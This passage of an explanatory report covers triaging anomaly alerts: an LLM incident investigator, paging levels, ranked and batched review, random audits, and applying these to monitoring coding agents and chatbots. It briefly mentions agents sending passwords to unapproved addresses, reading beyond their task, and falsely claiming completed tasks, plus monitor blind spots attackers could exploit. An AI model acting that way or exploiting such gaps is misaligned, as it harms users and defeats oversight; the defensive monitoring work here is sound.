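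Next, a language model proposes explanations, including harmless ones such as routine administration, and lists the evidence that would support or weaken each. The system searches the timeline for that evidence, leaving out the original alerts so that they don't bias the answer. After a second round, it raises a new alert if it has found malicious activity that the original alerts didn't cover. Signs of unusual behaviour add to the evidence but don't decide the verdict. Investigating an incident takes a median of 28 minutes, and running the language model costs a median of $2.04.

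Over 120 days, customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and marked 871 as correct, a precision of 80.1%, which is high for security alerts. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when an intruder's login can look like an unusual login by an employee.

The figure depends on which alerts customers chose to grade. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that feedback was sparse and uneven, although no small group of customers dominated it. If customers were three times as likely to grade a correct alert as a false one, precision over all alerts would be 57%. If annoyance made them three times as likely to grade a false alert as a correct one, precision would be 92%. The published margin of error, 77.6% to 82.3%, doesn't account for this bias. Having experts grade a random sample of alerts would remove it, though customers may know things about their own networks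 that outside experts don't.

Nobody knows the system's recall in live use. In a separate test, Microsoft's experts took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts about one phase of each attack, and checked whether the system could find that phase from the raw data. It recovered about two thirds of the hidden activity, with a precision of 97%. But this result came from GPT-5.4. The alerts that customers graded came from the older GPT-4.1, which did worse in the same test. The ten incidents were serious, multi-stage attacks, so suspicious activity nearby was likely to belong to them, which may be why precision was higher than in live use.

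The system can find an undefined step in an attack only if another step has already raised an alert. An attack that raises no alerts never becomes an incident, so the system never investigates it.

### Who should be interrupted

Much of the burden of anomaly detection comes from treating every high score as a reason to interrupt someone. Google recommends paging the on-call engineer only about urgent problems that the engineer can act on. According to Google, people can respond with urgency only a few times a day before they tire. It also recommends never setting an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except when auditing the security of very narrow parts of a system.

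Rabenstein (2016), in slides about monitoring at the music service SoundCloud, sets out three levels. A page needs action now, a ticket needs action eventually, and a log entry needs no action and is kept for diagnosis. The slides also describe an outage that set off a single page. In its review afterward, the company complained that more pages should have fired.

An operator of coding agents could use the same levels. An agent sending a working password to an unapproved address would justify paging someone. So would an attempt to log in with a decoy credential, which fits Google's exception for narrow security checks. Twenty sessions with the same unexplained behaviour could become a ticket, and a single session with a high anomaly score would stay in the log until somebody reviewed it.

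Google bases its support for the rule on experience, not an experiment. The team for its database service, Bigtable, once received so many alerts that it often missed problems that affected users. The team turned off its email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults.

Security teams should be careful with that example, since the chapter explicitly excludes the analysis of security breaches. A slow database stays slow, and users complain, until someone fixes it, but an intruder may leave before anyone looks. A team that moves anomaly scores out of the urgent queue therefore needs a fixed time to review them, or they will go unreviewed.

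### Ten emails a day

Ranked review gives analysts a fixed number of cases each day, starting with the most suspicious, instead of every case above an alert threshold. The team sets that number by how many cases it can read. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, searching about 370 million emails from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California for targeted messages that lure an employee to a fake page to steal a password.

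Novelty alone was useless as a signal because over 40% of sender names appeared in only one email. An alert for each new name would have produced more than 1.1 million alerts in under four years, or nearly 800 a day, even after using hindsight to exclude new senders who later became regular correspondents.

The detector considers only emails whose links somebody clicked. It describes each click by a few features, such as how often employees had visited the website before, and specifies whether high or low values of each feature are suspicious. A click scores one point for every other click that is no more suspicious than it on any feature. Suppose employees click links in three emails. Email A comes from an address first seen yesterday and links to a site that nobody has visited. Email B comes from an address first seen 40 days ago, and its site has had three visits. Email C comes from an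 address first seen 900 days ago, and its site has had none. A scores two points, because it is at least as suspicious as both of the others on both features. B and C score nothing, because B's site is less suspicious than the other two sites and C's address is less suspicious than the other two addresses.

A standard anomaly detector might rank C highest because 900 days is an unusual value, even though a long history makes a login less suspicious. One standard method flagged many harmless logins in the laboratory's data for similar reasons.

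| Method | Attacks found with about 10 alerts a day | Alerts a day needed to find 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' score | 17 of 19 | 10 |
| Kernel density estimation | 4 of 19 | 91 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 4 of 19 | 147 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 of 19 | 2,455 |

The 17 attacks included two successful thefts that the laboratory hadn't known about. If the detector had used its full budget throughout the 1,232-day test, there would have been about one attack for every 725 alerts, a precision of roughly 0.14%. That is very poor by the usual standards, but the laboratory's staff said that one analyst could clear a month's alerts in under 15 minutes. They dismissed over 98% of the alerts in about two seconds each by looking at the subject line, sender and link, and spent about 30 seconds on each of the others. A very small c in the cost formula can therefore make up for a very large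 A.

The list of 19 attacks came partly from alerts that earlier versions of the same detector raised, so it may be missing attacks that this kind of detector can't see. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, as the experiments with luggage scans found, so an analyst who spent two seconds on an email may have thrown out a real attack.

Ho and colleagues also knew that they were looking for stolen passwords, and chose the detector's features to match. Their result is good evidence that this method can find new examples of a known threat, but weaker evidence that it can find a threat nobody has imagined. An operator of AI agents could similarly rank sessions by features for which it is clear whether high or low values are suspicious, such as how much an agent reads beyond what its task needs. Reading an agent's session would probably take longer than reading a subject line, so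 the limit on alerts would have to be lower.

With a fixed budget, if several attacks arrive on one day, the first can push the others out of the ranking. Ho and colleagues suggest raising the budget on days with many real attacks.

### Reviewing groups and batches

Ranking also works badly when one kind of harmless but unusual input fills the top places. Swahili conversations could do this with the MOOD monitor that uses Mahalanobis distance. Grouping similar cases would let a reviewer deal with them together.

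DeepCASE, one of the systems in Ndichu and colleagues' survey, groups alerts that follow similar sequences of events, so analysts can judge each group instead of each alert. In tests on real alerts from companies, it reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. According to the survey, the system needs time to learn a new environment, and an attacker could in theory insert events to mislead it. DeepCASE was tested on security alerts, and conversations may be harder to group by what matters.

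Grouping can hide a threat, because a harmful conversation gets the same harmless label as the rest of its group. Suppose ten of 1,000 Swahili conversations are harmful. A reviewer who opens 20 at random has about an 82% chance of seeing only harmless ones. Adding harmless examples to the reference data, as MOOD's developers did, carries the same risk. It would be safer to dismiss only the alarm about unusual language and still send each conversation to the threat-specific detectors.

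Reviewing cases in scheduled batches spares analysts interruptions and lets them compare cases side by side. Some detectors of abnormal processing inside models also did better when they could examine a whole batch. However, batching delays detection. Ho and colleagues tried ranking all clicks together, but running this monthly could leave an attack undetected for up to a month. Their final detector instead ranks the past month's clicks every night, then raises an immediate alert if a new click would have made the list of top-ranked clicks.

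Anthropic has used a model for a delayed review of this kind. The model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, scoring the severity of any harm from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Because the review covered only flagged sessions, it could not reveal what the pipeline misses.

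### Checking what nobody flagged

A random audit can find threats that the monitor misses, because it samples conversations that raised no alert. It doesn't require knowing in advance what a threat looks like, but it works only if missed threats are fairly common. If a chatbot's monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations a day, the ten it misses might be among about ten million unflagged ones. A team that reads 500 of those at random each day would find a harmful one about every five and a half years.

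Sampling is better at catching common failures. If a model falsely claimed to have completed a task in one conversation in 500, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include some cases, with six on average. If reviewers found no failures in 3,000 conversations, the rule of three would put the true rate below 0.1%, which would still allow almost 10,000 failures a day.

The team can improve its odds of finding missed threats by sampling more heavily where threats are more likely, as long as it records each conversation's chance of being selected. Suppose it reads 100 of the 10,000 conversations that scored just below the alert threshold, and 400 of the other 10 million or so. Each threat found in the first sample represents about 100 missed threats, and each one in the second represents about 25,000. Adding these up gives an unbiased estimate of how many threats the monitor misses. However,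 a single threat found in the second sample would dominate the estimate, so the team would need many days of audits before trusting it.

A language model could read a much larger sample of conversations than analysts can and flag suspicious ones for them to review. If the model is similar to the monitor, it may miss the same threats, so analysts should still read some conversations that neither one flagged.

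### From a find to a detector

Once reviewers confirm a new kind of threat, the operator can define it and build a specific detector, with the necessary look-alikes and harmless tests. The Illinois supercomputing centre developed its successful rule for cryptocurrency mining this way, though that is only one case at one site. Freitas and Gharib's plans for future work include turning their system's finds into lasting detection rules.

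Teams can also use reviewers' verdicts to create exceptions for activity that repeatedly proves harmless. Ndichu and colleagues warn that such feedback can gradually suppress too many alerts, and that attackers could use it to create blind spots. For example, an intruder might repeat a harmless version of an action until the team stops checking it, then use the harmful version. Giving each exception an expiry date and auditing some of the events it suppresses would make this harder.

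Each new detector also adds false alerts. A hundred detectors that each wrongly flag one harmless conversation in a million would together raise about 1,000 false alerts a day at the chatbot, twice what its team can read. Google suggests considering for removal any alerting rule that is rarely used, for example less than once a quarter. That test would discard a good detector for a rare attack, because such a detector should almost never fire. A security team could instead replay a known example of the threat every few months, and retire detectors that no longer catch it or whose alerts cost more to review than the threat could plausibly cost the company.
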